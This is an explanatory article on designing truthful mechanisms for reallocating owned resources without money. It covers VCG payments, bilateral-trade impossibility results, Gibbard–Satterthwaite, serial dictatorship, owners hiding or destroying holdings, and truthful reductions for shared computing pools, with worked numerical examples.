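# Redistributing privately held resources without money: how to design truthful mechanisms

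## The coordinator's problem, with money and without it

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for group decisions when the people affected know things that the rule-maker does not. One of its problems is how to redistribute resources that already have owners. The participants may be people, firms, hospitals or public agencies, and some of what they own would do more good if another participant had it. A central coordinator collects reports from them and decides who ends up with what. It needs these reports because each participant alone knows how much it values the resources, or how much of them it owns.

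Sometimes the coordinator can pay people to cooperate. Blumrosen and Dobzinski (2018), in *Reallocation Mechanisms*, give the example of the US communications regulator, which has used auctions to move radio frequencies from television broadcasters to wireless phone companies. But law and ethics rule out payment for kidneys, and Kandasamy writes in *Mechanism Design with Money* that practical reasons rule it out in many everyday problems of sharing resources.

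A participant's *holdings* are the resources it owns at the start. A *mechanism* is a rule, which the coordinator announces in advance, for turning participants' reports into an allocation. A mechanism is *strategy-proof*, or truthful, if no participant can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. It is *individually rational* if no participant ends up worse off than by staying out. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This is a weak test, since giving everything to one person who wants all of it passes, because any change would hurt that person. Researchers therefore often add up everyone's value and compare totals. The *approximation ratio* is the best achievable total divided by the mechanism's total, in the worst case, so a ratio of 2 means that the mechanism always achieves at least half of the best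 total.

Leaving all holdings where they are is strategy-proof and individually rational, but it forgoes every useful trade. The difficulty is to reallocate holdings while keeping both properties.

### How payments produce truthful reports

Economists usually assume that participants have *quasi-linear utility*, meaning that a participant's benefit equals the value of the goods they receive, plus any money they receive, minus any money they pay. Someone who values a bicycle at 10 and pays 7 for it has a benefit of 3. This assumption implies that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a participant however rich or poor the outcome leaves them.

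Suppose three people value an item at 10, 7 and 4, and a coordinator wants to give it to the person who values it most. If the coordinator asks for their values and gives the item away for free, all three have reason to name an enormous figure, and the reports become useless. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* explains that charging the winner the amount they reported does not make the reports truthful either. The person with value 10 who reports 10 wins the item but gains nothing, so they will report less, ideally just over 7, and have to guess the second-highest value.

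William Vickrey's solution was to charge the winner the second-highest report. The person with value 10 now wins, pays 7 and gains 3. Reporting any other value above 7 would leave the price at 7, and reporting less than 7 would forfeit that gain. The person with value 7 could win only by reporting more than 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7. The person with value 4 would lose 6 in the same way. Participants' reports affect whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, so they gain nothing by misreporting.

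The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG) extends this idea to any allocation problem in which participants have quasi-linear utility. The coordinator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, then pays each participant the sum of the others' reported values for that allocation, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. A participant's own value plus this payment equals the total value of the allocation minus an amount the participant cannot influence. Each participant therefore shares the coordinator's interest in making the total as large as possible, and a false report cannot increase that total.

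The subtracted amount determines whether participants pay or are paid. In the auction, it is the best total the others could reach if the participant were absent. For the winner that is 7, and the others get nothing from the chosen allocation, so the winner pays 7. For each loser it is 10, which cancels the winner's value of 10, so the losers pay nothing.

When participants bring the resources themselves, the coordinator can end up paying. Suppose two people each own one shoe of a pair. The pair is worth 10 to either of them, and a single shoe is worth nothing. Under VCG, the coordinator pays each participant the value the other gets from the outcome, minus the value the other could get without that participant's shoe. The subtracted value is zero here because one shoe is worth nothing. One person gets the pair and no money, and the other gets 10 in money because the pair is worth 10 to the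 winner. Both gain 10, and the coordinator loses 10.

The coordinator can avoid that bill by subtracting a different amount. If it subtracts the other person's full value for the pair, the rule becomes Vickrey's auction: the winner pays 10, the coordinator keeps it, and the two owners gain nothing from their shoes. If it subtracts half of that value, the winner pays 5, the loser receives 5, and the coordinator breaks even. It breaks even only because the two values are equal. With values of 10 and 6, the winner pays 3, the loser receives 5, and the coordinator is 2 short.

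Without money, the coordinator can toss a coin for the pair. Neither owner risks anything, since a lone shoe is worthless, and neither can lie about a value because the coordinator doesn't ask for one. If both value the pair at 10, each expects a benefit of 5 and the toss loses nothing in total. If the values are 10 and 6, the expected total is 8, while the maximum is 10. The coordinator cannot close that gap, because if a higher claim improved an owner's odds, both owners would claim as much as they could.

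### The limits of payment

Neither shoe owner could hold out for compensation, because neither had anything usable to give up. A seller who can keep using an item without trading is in a stronger position. Suppose the seller values the item at 4 and a buyer values it at 10. Under VCG, with no payments when there is no trade, the buyer pays the seller's value, 4, and the seller receives the buyer's value, 10. Each gains 6, but the trade creates only 6 in total, so the coordinator has to supply the other 6.

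Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no payment scheme escapes this problem. They considered one seller and one buyer with quasi-linear utility, whose values are drawn independently from overlapping intervals, with positive density throughout each. Instead of strategy-proofness, they required only that telling the truth be each side's best choice on average when the other side is honest, and that neither side expect to lose by taking part. Even under these weaker requirements, no mechanism moves the item exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does, unless an outsider puts in money.

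They worked out the case where both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The smallest sufficient subsidy averages 1/6. This equals the whole expected gain from trading, since the buyer has the higher value half of the time and the average difference is then 1/3. With no subsidy, the best rule trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. It yields an expected gain of 9/64, about 84 per cent of the ideal. A simple bargaining game achieves the same result. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium the seller overstates and the buyer understates, by just enough to prevent trades with gains below 1/4.

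The theorem depends on its assumptions, and Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves gave a case where it fails. The seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a posted price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia drop the assumption of quasi-linear utility and find that two people can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk, or if their wealth affects their valuations strongly enough.

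Recent work has settled how much private information can reduce the value created by trade in the standard case. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best feasible mechanism always secures at least half of the ideal gains from trade, and that no larger fraction holds for every pair of distributions. The guaranteed fraction is higher for total value, which includes what the item is worth to a seller who keeps it. *Sharp Second-Best Welfare in Bilateral and Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026) shows that this fraction is about 0.888, and that the same bound holds in markets with many buyers and sellers where each trades at most one item.

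Requiring full strategy-proofness lowers the achievable gain further. Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) argue in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* that it forces a fixed price. For any given report by the buyer, the sum the seller receives cannot depend on the seller's own report, or the seller would report whatever raises it. Likewise, the buyer's payment cannot depend on the buyer's own report. If the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives, the price can depend on neither report, so the coordinator must set it beforehand. In the example with values between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is 1/2, which gives an expected gain of 1/8, three quarters of the ideal. Across all distributions, no fixed price can guarantee more than about 0.738 of the ideal total value. Dobzinski and Shaulker reach 0.746 by letting the buyer make a single offer above a minimum price, which is truthful for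 the seller but not for the buyer.

Blumrosen and Dobzinski extended these requirements beyond a single buyer and seller. They looked for mechanisms that are strategy-proof, individually rational and subsidy-free, and measured how much of the best total value these mechanisms achieve. They start with a fixed price equal to the seller's median value, which the seller's value exceeds half of the time. This price always secures at least half of the best total value, and the proof takes the buyer's value as given.

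- If it lies below the median, the seller keeps the item. The most that trading could have added is the median times one half, since the seller's value falls below the buyer's at most half of the time. The seller's own expected value is already at least that much.
- If it lies at or above the median, the item reaches the buyer half of the time, and otherwise stays with a seller who values it above the median. That again comes to at least half of the ideal.

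If the seller's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the buyer's value is 8, the price is 5 and the expected total value is 7.75, compared with an ideal of 8.2. No strategy-proof mechanism that relies on the distribution of only one side can guarantee more than half of the ideal total in every case.

The same approach yields a constant fraction of the best total for partners who each own a share of an asset, and for participants who trade a divisible good when each extra unit is worth less to them. For exchanges of bundles of different indivisible items, the approximation ratio instead grows slowly with the largest number of items anyone owns, from 8 when nobody owns more than one to about 23 for ten. The difficulty is raising the money to pay the sellers. If one buyer wants only item *a* and another wants only item *b*, neither displaces the other, so VCG charges them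 nothing, leaving no money to pay the owner of both items. Blumrosen and Dobzinski solve this by splitting the participants at random into buyers and sellers, offering each seller the median value of its bundle, and penalising allocations among the buyers so that their payments always cover what the sellers are due. In all these settings, they assume that the coordinator knows exactly who owns what. If it does not, an owner can also cheat by hiding holdings, sometimes profitably.

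### Choosing without payments

Without money, the options for strategy-proof rules are generally very limited. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, two years later, proved the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies when a group must choose one of at least three outcomes, every outcome can win under some set of reports, participants may rank the outcomes in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance. The only strategy-proof rules are then dictatorships, in which one fixed participant always gets its favourite. Majority voting is strategy-proof with two outcomes, but with three, a voter whose favourite has no hope of winning may do better by voting for a second choice.

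Nisan's proof uses a strategy-proof rule to rank all the outcomes. One outcome ranks above another if the rule selects it when both are moved to the top of everyone's list. Strategy-proofness guarantees that these comparisons form a consistent order that meets the conditions of Arrow's theorem. According to that earlier theorem, any such order must copy one participant's ranking.

Private goods offer a way around the theorem because that first step fails. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are to share out three flats. There are six possible allocations, but Ana cares only about which flat she gets. She is indifferent between the two allocations that give her flat 1, so she cannot truthfully rank one above the other. The theorem assumes that all rankings are possible, and here many are not. Payments work for a related reason, because everybody wants more money. Nebel and Mattmüller (2019), in *Mechanisms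 Without Money*, present money and restricted preferences as two ways around the same theorem. Schummer and Vohra (2007), in *Mechanism Design without Money*, find good strategy-proof mechanisms for settings where people trade single indivisible items, where they match with one another, and where they choose a point on a line and each prefers points closer to a personal ideal.

The simplest mechanism for private goods is *serial dictatorship*. The coordinator fixes an order of participants without looking at their reports, then gives each in turn their favourite of the remaining items, according to their report. This is strategy-proof because a participant's report does not affect what earlier participants take, so a false report cannot get them anything better than their true favourite among what remains. It is also Pareto efficient, provided that nobody is indifferent between two items.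 Any change that hurts nobody must leave the first participant with their favourite item, the second with their favourite of the rest, and so on down the order.

Drawing the order by lot makes the procedure fairer, and for the two shoe owners it is the same as the coin toss. For the procedure to be truthful, though, participants must be able to rank everything. The lecture notes *Mechanism Design without Money* (2025) give the example of students who may list only four courses when they register. A student who lists four popular courses risks getting none of them, and so has a reason to guess what the others will choose.

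Serial dictatorship also does not account for who owned what at the start. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal own flats 1, 2 and 3, and value them as follows.

| | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (owns flat 1) | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben (owns flat 2) | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Cal (owns flat 3) | 3 | 8 | 5 |

If the order is Ben, Cal, Ana, then Ben takes flat 1, Cal takes flat 2, and Ana moves from a flat worth 9 to her into one worth 2. The result is Pareto efficient, because undoing it would make Ben worse off, but Ana would have been better off keeping her own flat. If Ben and Cal had swapped flats instead, both would have gained, Ana would have kept hers, and the total value would have been 24 instead of 20.

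## When owners can hold back part of what they own and still use it

A coordinator who reallocates flats can look up who owns which one. Stocks of food, fuel or equipment are harder to check, and their owners can report less than they have. *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games* (Thomson, 1979) mentions false reports of oil reserves as a well-known case. The damage depends on what owners can do with the unreported part, and they have the strongest reason to hide it when they can still use all of it. Economists use the term *withholding* for cases where an owner reports less than they have, trades on the basis of that report, and consumes the rest in private.

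Suppose Ana owns 10 apples and Ben owns 10 pears, and each gets a benefit equal to the square root of the product of their apples and pears. People with these tastes spend half of their wealth on each fruit. The coordinator asks what each person owns and applies the market-clearing exchange rate, at which the apples offered equal the apples others want to buy. If both are honest, the rate is one pear per apple. Ana sells 5 apples for 5 pears, and each ends with 5 of each fruit and a benefit of 5.

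Suppose Ana hides 4 apples. The coordinator sees 6 apples and 10 pears, so the rate rises to 10/6, or about 1.67 pears per apple. Ana sells half of her reported apples, which is 3, and receives 5 pears. She adds the 4 hidden apples to the 3 she kept and ends with 7 apples and 5 pears. Ben ends with 3 apples and 5 pears. Ana's benefit rises from 5 to about 5.92, and Ben's falls to about 3.87.

The result is inefficient because the coordinator divided only the 6 apples it knew about. In a small trade, Ana would now accept about 0.71 pears per apple, while Ben would give up to 1.67. If she gave him one apple for one pear, she would have 6 of each fruit, he would have 4 of each, and both would be better off.

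Ana has no reason to stop at reporting 4 apples. Ben always spends 5 of his pears on apples, so she receives 5 pears however few apples she reports. If she reported a single apple, she would sell half of it for 5 pears. Ben can do the same with his pears. If both report 6, each ends with 7 of their own fruit and 3 of the other's, for a benefit of about 4.58, less than if both had been honest. Each would still gain by reporting even less, until trade almost stops. Other tastes give milder results. Thomson found that honesty is not an equilibrium in general. He constructed some economies whose equilibria are close to the honest outcome and others whose equilibria are close to no trade.

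### When destroying goods pays

If Ana destroyed the 4 apples, she would end with 3 apples and 5 pears, and her benefit would fall to 3.87. The higher price of her apples would exactly offset the smaller number she sold, so she would get the same 5 pears but have fewer apples to eat.

An owner can gain by destroying part of a good when its price rises faster than its quantity falls. Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg published such a case in 1974, and *Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments* (Lahiri, 2008) gives a formula for preferences that produce it. Suppose Ana owns 20 sacks of grain and Ben owns 10 jars of oil. Both value a bundle with at most two jars for every three sacks at the number of sacks plus 8 times the number of jars. They value a bundle with relatively more oil at 3.8 times the total number of sacks and jars. The price of grain relative to oil is therefore low when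 grain is plentiful and much higher when it is scarce.

| | Ana's final sacks and jars | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana reports all 20 sacks | 4 and 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Ana destroys 10 sacks | 5 and 5 | 38 | 38 |
| Ana hides 10 sacks | 15 and 5 | 55 | 38 |

With 20 sacks on the market, a jar trades for 8 sacks, so all of Ana's grain would buy only 2.5 jars. With 10 sacks, a jar trades for one sack, and her remaining grain would buy 10 jars. Hiding the grain has the same effect on the price and lets her keep it.

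### Partners and second identities

An owner who cannot hide goods may be able to transfer them to someone else. Aumann and Peleg were responding to a 1974 example by David Gale in which people gain by reshuffling their holdings before the market opens. In the grain market, suppose Ana gives 10 sacks to Cal, who owns nothing and wants only grain. Cal keeps the sacks, so the exchange rate is the same as if she had destroyed them. Ana's benefit rises from 20 to 38, Cal gains 10 sacks, and Ben bears the loss. Ana could not gain this way with Ben as her partner. Market-clearing exchange is efficient before and after the gift, and the total amount of goods is the same, so any gain for her would be a loss for him and he would refuse.

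Checking the total amount of goods does not prevent this kind of manipulation, nor does checking each person's holdings if people can register twice. In the fruit market, Ana could register a fictitious cousin who owns 4 of her 10 apples and wants only apples. The cousin would keep the 4 apples, the rate would again be 1.67, and Ana would end with 7 apples and 5 pears.

*New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* (Thomson, 2012) shows that market-clearing rates also reward people for splitting their holdings with a real outsider, for merging them with a partner who then leaves, and for staying out. In the example of staying out, two traders each own 100 units of each of two goods, and a third owns 140 of each. When all three take part, the first two each sell 40 units of the first good for 40 of the second. If the second trader stays out, a unit of the first good trades for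 two units of the second instead of one, and the first trader sells 42.5 units for 85. The first two traders then have 157.5 units of the first good and 285 of the second between them, compared with 120 and 280 when all three take part, and can divide these so that both gain.

The same trick works with single, indivisible items. Fujinaka and Wakayama (2025), in *Endowment manipulations involving population variations in object exchange problems*, proved that under every individually rational rule, a person can sometimes gain by staying out and trading afterwards. Their proof needs only three owners. Suppose Ben and Cal both like Ana's flat best, then each other's, then their own. Ana likes Cal's flat best, then her own, then Ben's.

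- If the rule gives Ana's flat to Ben, Cal can stay out. Ana will not accept Ben's flat, so she keeps her own, and she and Cal then swap. Both get their favourite.
- If the rule does not give Ana's flat to Ben, Ana can stay out. Ben and Cal swap, and Ben then trades Cal's flat for Ana's. Both Ana and Ben get their favourite.

The second case assumes that the rule makes Ben and Cal swap when only they take part. Otherwise, one of them could stay out and arrange the swap privately. Hospitals that manage several patient-donor pairs face a similar temptation in kidney exchanges.

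### Why efficient rules invite withholding

Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1979 that no rule that is both Pareto efficient and individually rational can prevent withholding, so replacing market-clearing rates with another such rule does not solve the problem. A rule has to work for every set of tastes and holdings, so one case in which every such rule fails is enough to prove the theorem.

Suppose Ana and Ben each want apples and pears in equal numbers, and a surplus of either fruit is worth very little to them. Each person's benefit is then close to the smaller of the two amounts they hold. One exact version, for *x* apples and *y* pears, is (*x*⁻ⁿ + *y*⁻ⁿ)^(−1/*n*), with *n* large. Since their tastes are the same and a surplus still has some value, an efficient rule must give both of them apples and pears in the same proportion. Efficient rules can therefore differ only in how large a share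 of the total each person receives.

Ana owns 17 apples and 1 pear, and Ben owns 1 apple and 9 pears. Together they have 18 apples and 10 pears, so pears are scarce and their benefits add up to about 10. Either owner can do well by hiding everything except one apple and one pear.

- If Ana does so, the coordinator sees 2 apples and 10 pears. Apples now appear scarce, and each person has reported one. Individual rationality therefore requires the rule to give each of them about half of everything, which is 1 apple and 5 pears. Ana adds her 16 hidden apples and has a benefit of about 5.
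- If Ben does so, the coordinator sees 18 apples and 2 pears. Each again gets about half, which is 9 apples and 1 pear. Ben adds his 8 hidden pears and has a benefit of about 9.

To keep both of them honest, the rule would have to give Ana about 5 pears and Ben about 9 when they report everything, but there are only 10.

Hidden goods may spoil, or their owner may have to sell them at a loss. Thomson extended the theorem in 1987 to owners who recover only part of what they hide. The example can be extended too. Suppose four fifths of anything hidden is lost, and that Ana owns 99 apples and 9 pears while Ben owns 1 apple and 11 pears. If Ana reports 9 of each fruit, she gets nine tenths of the reported total, including 18 pears, and recovers enough apples to go with them. If Ben instead reports 1 of each, he gets one pear from the coordinator and recovers 2 of the 10 he hid, for a benefit of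 about 3. For honest reporting to be at least as good for both, they would need about 21 pears between them, but there are only 20. A case like this exists however small the fraction that owners recover.

These examples rely heavily on individual rationality, but dropping that requirement does not prevent withholding. Yi (1991), in *Manipulation via Withholding*, proved that every Pareto efficient rule is open to withholding, whether owners recover all of what they hide or only part of it. When they recover all of it, the result follows from Postlewaite's theorem. An owner who hides everything ends with at least their original holdings, so a rule that never rewards withholding must leave honest owners at least that well off. Such a rule is individually rational, and Postlewaite's theorem then applies. This argument fails when part of the hidden goods is lost, because hiding everything no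 longer guarantees an owner their original holdings.

Wei's *Manipulation and implementation of resource allocation mechanisms* shows that when owners can withhold goods and still use them, honesty can be an equilibrium of an efficient and individually rational mechanism only if the initial holdings were already efficient, so that no trade was needed. The result assumes that people want more of each good as they become richer.

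The incentive to hide goods weakens as the number of participants grows. If the fruit market has 100 apple owners and 100 pear owners, each with 10 pieces of fruit, and everyone else is honest, the best Ana can do is hide about a twentieth of one apple, because her report barely changes the exchange rate. *Existence of Equilibrium for Walrasian Endowment Games* (Safra, 1983) proves more generally that, with enough people of each type, the game in which everyone may misreport their holdings has equilibria close to the honest market outcome.

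### What payments can do

Money does not solve the problem by itself. In another of Lahiri's examples, two people have quasi-linear utility, and one of them owns the entire stock of a good. Suppose the owner, Ana, has 6 units, and each person values the first two units at 10 apiece and any further unit at 1. The market-clearing price is 1, and Ana's benefit after trading is 24. If she destroys 3 units, the price rises to 10 and her benefit to 30. If she hides them instead, her benefit is at least 33.

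Payments that do not follow the market price can make honesty worthwhile. Suppose Ana owns two units of a good, the first worth 1 to her and the second worth 1/2. Ben owns none and values each unit at 2, so both units should go to him. Lahiri considers a rule that pays Ana only what her reported units are worth to her and leaves the rest of the gain to Ben. She would lose by destroying a unit, since her payment would fall from 1.5 to 1. But if she hides one, she receives 1 for the other and keeps a unit worth 1 to her, for a total of 2 instead of 1.5.

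The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule pays Ana the value that Ben receives. She gets 4 if she reports both units, but only 3 if she hides one, from a payment of 2 and a unit worth 1 to her. However many participants and goods there are, owners don't benefit from hiding goods, because they gain under this rule only if the final allocation has a higher total value. The coordinator could have chosen that allocation if it had known about the hidden goods, so hiding them cannot increase the total.

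The drawback is again a deficit, here of 2.5, which equals the whole gain from the trade. A fixed price between 1 and 2 per unit would avoid the deficit, but the coordinator would need to know enough about the values to set that price.

### Why exaggeration is easier to catch

Owners may also gain by claiming more than they have. Suppose Ana truthfully reports her 10 apples but also claims 5 pears she does not have. The reported totals are then 10 apples and 15 pears, so the coordinator sets a rate of 1.5 pears per apple. At that rate Ana would want 10 pears, and she appears to have 5 already, so the coordinator has her sell 3.33 apples for 5 more. She ends with 6.67 apples and 5 pears, instead of the 5 of each she would get by reporting honestly.

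Safra assumes that the only test of a report is whether the owner can deliver what the trades require. Ana passes this test because she has to deliver only apples. A coordinator who asks to see the pears, or requires everyone to deposit what they claim to own, will catch her. She could get round a deposit if she found an outsider to lend her 5 pears, which she would return afterwards. Thomson (2010), in *Borrowing-proofness of the Lindahl rule in Kolm triangle economies*, notes that proof of ownership is a practical remedy for exaggeration, while an owner can withhold goods without anyone's help. To prove that Ana is hiding nothing, the coordinator would have to search everywhere she might keep apples.

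Thomson also studied the Lindahl rule, which finances a shared facility by charging each person an individual price for it. He found that under two standard assumptions about tastes, nobody gains by borrowing before the rule runs, but some people still gain by withholding.

### One-sided lies and the revelation principle

The *revelation principle* holds that whatever a mechanism achieves, the coordinator can also achieve by asking people directly what they own, under a rule that makes honest answers optimal. A more elaborate procedure, such as several rounds of offers, therefore gains nothing.

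A coordinator can replace any mechanism in which each participant has a best strategy with one in which participants report their holdings and the coordinator carries out the best strategy for someone with those holdings. Lying to the coordinator then has the same effect as acting like someone with different holdings in the original mechanism. Participants can't gain by lying, because acting that way in the original mechanism was no better than their own best strategy.

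This argument assumes that people could act like somebody else in the original mechanism, which may not be true when they can lie in only one direction. Suppose owners can understate their apples but not overstate them, and somebody with 6 apples does best in the original mechanism by showing 3. Somebody with 10 apples who claims to have 6 in the truthful mechanism then gets what they would have got by showing 3 in the original. They could already have done that, so the lie gives them nothing new. The principle holds whenever lies chain together in this way, so that if an owner of 10 can pass for an owner of 6, and an owner of 6 can pass for an owner of 3, then an owner of 10 can also pass for an owner of 3. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont identified this condition in 1986.

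The condition holds when owners can hide any amount, so a more elaborate procedure cannot get round Postlewaite's theorem by giving each owner a best strategy that doesn't depend on the others. It fails if there is a limit on how much they can hide. Suppose three farmers have 10, 8 and 6 crates of food, and each can hide only 2. All three want an aid parcel, and the coordinator wants to give one to everybody except farmers with 10 crates. If it asks for honest reports and gives parcels to those who report 8 or 6, the farmer with 10 will report 8. If it gives parcels only to those who report 6, it achieves its aim, but only because the farmer with 8 hides 2 and lies. The farmer with 10 cannot hide enough to qualify.

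## When hidden resources are useless to their owner: turning an algorithm into a truthful mechanism

Some resources, unlike food or fuel, have no use outside the coordinator's scheme. For example, a university department may have to run all its computing jobs on a shared cluster, so any processors it doesn't report stand idle. Hiding them is the same as destroying them, so Postlewaite's theorem about withholding no longer applies. Whether owners report honestly still depends on the mechanism, since Ana gained in the grain market even by destroying half of her grain.

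*Mechanism design for resource allocation* (Liu, Liu and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to remove such incentives. Each starts with an algorithm that finds the best allocation when the coordinator knows everyone's holdings, and turns it into a strategy-proof mechanism. Computer scientists call this a *black-box reduction* because it uses the algorithm's answers without depending on how the algorithm finds them.

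The model rests on four assumptions:

- A participant's only secret is how much it brings.
- The coordinator knows what everyone needs and how much they benefit from any allocation.
- A participant's benefit depends only on what the coordinator allocates to it, so hidden resources add nothing.
- Participants can report less than they have but not more. Liu and colleagues argue that exaggerated reports lead to allocations that the coordinator cannot deliver, so it can detect and punish them.

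The model also needs two conditions. *Resource monotonicity* means that reporting less never makes a new allocation feasible. Most pools satisfy this, because the coordinator can leave extra resources unused. *Continuity* means that, starting from any allocation that makes the worst-off participant as well off as possible, the coordinator can lower any one participant's benefit to any smaller amount without changing anyone else's. This is easy with processor time, since the coordinator can leave some of a participant's share idle, but generally impossible with flats, because the coordinator cannot take away a quarter of one.

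### Levelling everyone down

One of the two reductions is for the *max-min objective*, which is to make the worst-off participant as well off as possible.

1. The coordinator collects the reports and runs the algorithm that maximises the lowest benefit.
2. It finds the lowest benefit in the result.
3. It goes through the participants one at a time and lowers each one's benefit to that level, leaving the others' unchanged.
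4. It carries out the resulting allocation.

Suppose Ana owns 10 processors and 2 units of memory, and Ben owns 2 processors and 10 units of memory. Each job needs one of each. Alone, each could run 2 jobs. Together they have 12 processors and 12 units of memory, enough for 6 jobs each. If Ana hides 4 processors, the pool has only 8 processors, and each gets 4 jobs.

Everyone ends with the same benefit, the highest minimum that the reported resources allow. If Ana reports less, every allocation that remains feasible was already feasible, so this highest minimum cannot rise, and neither can her benefit. The same holds if several participants hide resources together. Nobody gains, including those who hid nothing, so nobody has a reason to bribe others to hide resources.

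Levelling also exposes any exaggeration that would raise the common benefit. Honest reports give the highest common benefit that the real resources allow, so if a false claim raised it, the coordinator would run short when it tried to deliver.

The assumption that hidden resources are useless is essential. If Ana could run private jobs on the side, she could hide 2 processors and both her units of memory. The pool would then have 10 of each resource, enough for each participant to run 5 jobs, and she would run 2 more on her own for a total of 7.

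Reductions are harder to find in the standard setting with payments, where participants' values are usually the private information. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2013), in *Understanding Incentives*, found one that works for any objective, including a form of max-min fairness. It requires an algorithm that maximises the objective plus a term that adjusts participants' values to account for their incentives. Some simple problems have no efficient reduction even with payments. *The Complexity of Black-Box Mechanism Design with Priors* (2019) proves this for maximising the expected value of the goods allocated to a single buyer when only certain sets of goods may be allocated. Liu and colleagues have an easier task because their coordinator already knows everyone's preferences and owners can lie in only one direction.

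### Why the coordinator cannot hand out everything that is left

Levelling can leave resources idle. Suppose the coordinator has 10 public processors and Ana owns 4 graphics chips. Cal's jobs need one processor and one chip each, while Ana's need only one processor each. Cal can run at most 4 jobs, so the highest minimum they can both reach is 4 jobs. Levelling gives each of them 4 jobs and leaves 2 processors idle.

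Giving Ana those 2 processors, which Cal cannot use, would reward her for hiding chips. If she reported all 4 chips, she would have 6 jobs. If she hid 3, Cal could run only one job, and Ana would get the other 9 processors. If she hid all 4, she would get all 10.

No rule removes this conflict. A rule that meets the max-min objective must let Cal run as many jobs as there are reported chips, up to 5. If the rule also wastes nothing, it must give Ana all the other processors, so she gets more processors by reporting fewer chips. A truthful max-min rule must therefore sometimes leave processors idle.

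Levelling wastes more than it has to, though. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the waste and ask whether another strategy-proof mechanism could reach the same minimum with a higher total. In this example, one can if the coordinator reserves 5 processors for Ana whatever she reports and lets Cal use the other 5 with Ana's chips. Ana has no reason to hide anything, because her share does not depend on her report. Cal still runs 4 jobs, so the minimum is still 4, and Ana runs 5 instead of 4. The difference grows when chips are scarcer. With 100 processors and one chip, levelling gives each of them one job and leaves 98 processors idle, while reserving half gives Ana 50 jobs and Cal one.

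Bargaining theory has a similar trade-off. Under levelling, nobody loses when another participant contributes more. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, showed that if the members of a group must never lose when the group becomes able to achieve more, then under some further weak conditions the rule has to equalise their gains. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, cite a known result that with three or more people, no bargaining rule can meet this kind of requirement, treat people in identical positions alike and always be Pareto efficient. Strategy-proofness is a weaker requirement, that owners never lose by contributing more themselves, so a coordinator who needs only strategy-proofness has more rules to choose from.

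### Serving participants in order

The other reduction is Pareto efficient but does not protect the worst-off. The coordinator fixes an order of participants and chooses the allocation that is best for the first, breaking ties in favor of the second, then the third, and so on. If participants have outside options, the coordinator considers only allocations that leave everyone at least as well off as staying out. Liu and colleagues call the result *serially optimal*. It resembles serial dictatorship, except that participants bring the resources and the private information is how much they bring.

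If each participant's holdings can be described by a single number and two further conditions hold, an algorithm that finds the serially optimal allocation is strategy-proof without adjustment.

Suppose Ana brings 6 processors and Ben brings 4. They have 7 jobs each, and every job needs one processor. If Ana goes first, she gets 7 processors and Ben gets 3. If Ben hides one processor, Ana still gets 7 and Ben gets 2.

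The main condition, which Liu and colleagues call *monotone utility*, applies to every participant who gets more than its outside option. If such a participant reports slightly less, the coordinator must be able to keep everyone else's benefit unchanged while reducing that participant's benefit only slightly. In the example, if Ben hides half a processor, the coordinator can keep Ana at 7 and give Ben 2.5.

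To see why this makes honesty optimal, suppose Ben hides a little and ends up better off. The new allocation was also feasible when he was honest, but the coordinator did not choose it, so it must leave somebody ahead of Ben worse off. By the condition, the coordinator could have kept everyone else at their old benefit even after Ben hid some of his resources. That allocation would be better for the first person made worse off and no worse for anyone ahead of them, so the coordinator would have chosen it instead. Hiding a little therefore never helps Ben. Hiding a lot amounts to hiding a little many times, so it cannot help him either, provided that his benefit never jumps as his report changes, which is the other condition.

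In the graphics-chip example, monotone utility fails if Cal goes first. Cal gets 4 jobs and Ana gets 6. If Ana hides half a chip, the coordinator cannot keep Cal at 4 jobs, because Ana's jobs use no chips and so she has none to give back. Cal gets fewer jobs, and Ana gets the freed processor time. She can again get 9 jobs by hiding 3 chips. If Ana goes first, she has no reason to hide anything, but she takes all 10 processors, so her chips are no use to anyone.

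An owner may also lose nothing by hiding resources from a strategy-proof mechanism. For example, when Ana and Ben pool 10 processors and Ana goes first, she can hide 3 of her 6 and still get 7 jobs, while Ben's share falls from 3 jobs to none.

A variant makes this less likely by serving larger contributors first. The coordinator multiplies each participant's report by a publicly announced weight and orders the participants by the results. Nobody then comes ahead of a participant with a larger weighted contribution, a property Liu and colleagues call *order envy-freeness*. With equal weights, Ana still goes first if she reports all 6 processors. If she hides 3, Ben goes first with 4, takes all 7 reported processors, and leaves her with nothing.

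The variant is still strategy-proof if monotone utility and the absence of jumps hold for every possible order. Hiding resources can move a participant down the order and shrink the pool. Moving down never helps, because the coordinator then has to satisfy more people before considering that participant. For any fixed place in the order, hiding does not help either, by the argument above.

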